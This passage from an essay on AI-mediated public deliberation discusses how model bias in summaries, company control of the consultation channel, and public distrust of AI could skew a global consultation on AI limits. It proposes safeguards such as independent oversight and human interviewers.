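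This doesn't prove that the models would write a biased summary. A secular journalist can report a religious person's views accurately, and a model might too. But the near-identical opinions on Habermolt suggest that a model's assumptions can affect what it writes for other people. Tessler and colleagues add that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't use standard English. Breaking the results down by region wouldn't fix this if the same model summarised every region. It would help if people from each region checked the summary against a random sample of the original answers.

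The companies' control of the channel is a harder problem. They would be asking their own users what limits to put on their products, and could influence the answers through the wording, the choice of users or the follow-up questions. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. Weinberg compares private control of deliberation tools to privatising the machinery of elections. An independent body could reduce the risk by writing the questions, holding the anonymised answers and having someone else repeat the analysis. It would still depend on the companies to deliver the questions and pass on the answers unaltered.

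Finally, some people don't want to deliberate through AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an "AI penalty" among 1,850 respondents in Germany. They were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by humans, and they expected it to be of lower quality. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI's role in society. Similarly, in the pluralistic agents experiment, people who used AI more and liked it more were more satisfied with all three processes. Most people have never tried deliberating with AI, so experience might change their minds. The Habermas Machine's good ratings don't contradict the AI penalty, because they came from people who had already agreed to take part.

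Consulting people through a chatbot would bias the results more when the subject is AI than for most other subjects, because people who distrust AI would be the least likely to reply, and many of them don't use chatbots at all. Landemore's plan leaves face-to-face meetings until the third tier, which would happen only if there is time. Without that tier, the global statement on what AI should never do would come mostly from people who are comfortable talking to AI. Human interviewers could reach some of the others by phone or in person during the first tier.
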